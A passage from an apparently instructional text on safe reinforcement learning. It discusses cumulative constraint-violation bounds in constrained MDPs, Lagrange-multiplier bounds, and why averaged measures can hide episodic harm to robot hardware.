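| 1 in 10,000 | 87% | 31% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 98.8% |

Sample efficiency matters most in the two middle rows. A very fragile robot breaks with either method. A very sturdy one survives both, so the choice can rest on time and reward. Real contacts also differ in severity, and an untrained policy may well cause the worst ones. If so, a method that shortens only the steady phase protects the hardware less than its total number of contacts suggests.

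### Bounds on cumulative violation

Theorists have studied safety during learning in tabular CMDPs, which have so few states and actions that an algorithm can keep separate statistics for each combination. As and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta with laying the foundation for this setting. Work of this kind studies the excess over the limit, added up over K episodes:

R(K) = sum over episodes k of [ J_c(π_k) − d ]

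where π_k is the policy in episode k. A typical bound has the form C√K, with a constant C that grows with the number of states and actions. The average excess per episode then shrinks towards zero, but the sum may keep growing. The expected total number of violations is

K d + R(K)

Suppose d = 25 and C = 500. After 1,000 episodes, the allowance K d is 25,000 and the bound on the excess is about 15,800. After 10,000 episodes, they are 250,000 and 50,000. A more efficient algorithm has a smaller C. Halving C would lower the bound by about 7,900 after 1,000 episodes and by 25,000 after 10,000, but it wouldn't change the allowance. This matches the split into two phases, since better learning reduces the excess but only a shorter run or a stricter limit reduces the allowance.

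Such bounds give little practical reassurance for a robot with a camera, because there are so many possible images that C becomes meaningless.

The Lagrange multiplier itself gives a simple bound that doesn't depend on the number of states. If gradient ascent uses the policy's true expected cost, each update raises λ by at least η times the excess. It can be more than that only because λ can't fall below zero. Adding up all the updates gives

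R(K) ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / η

where K now counts updates. As long as λ stays bounded, so does the accumulated excess. But R(K) lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones, and oscillating multipliers produce plenty of both. In the earlier example of gradient ascent, with ten episodes per round, the cost swings above the limit and back twice in the first 27 rounds. Its average is then 27.9 unsafe steps per episode, only slightly over the limit of 25, and the accumulated excess is about 780 steps. Yet the policy was over the limit in 14 of the 27 rounds, and the excess in those rounds alone comes to about 3,120 steps.

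A stricter measure adds up max(0, J_c(π_k) − d), so that a cautious policy can't cancel out the violations of an earlier one. The right measure depends on the kind of harm. If every unsafe step causes the same small amount of wear, offsetting is harmless because the total wear is the same. But offsetting can hide serious damage if a motor burns out after stalling for one second, or 50 steps. Suppose one robot stalls its motor for 25 steps in each of 100 episodes, and a second robot does so for 50 steps in half of the episodes and never in the rest. Both have an R(K) of zero, but the second robot burns out its motor and the first does not.

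If the second robot alternates between two policies, the strict measure detects the difference and gives an excess of 1,250 steps. If a single policy produces both kinds of episode by chance, its expected cost is exactly 25, so the strict measure is also zero. Detecting that danger requires a measure of individual episodes, such as the CVaR.
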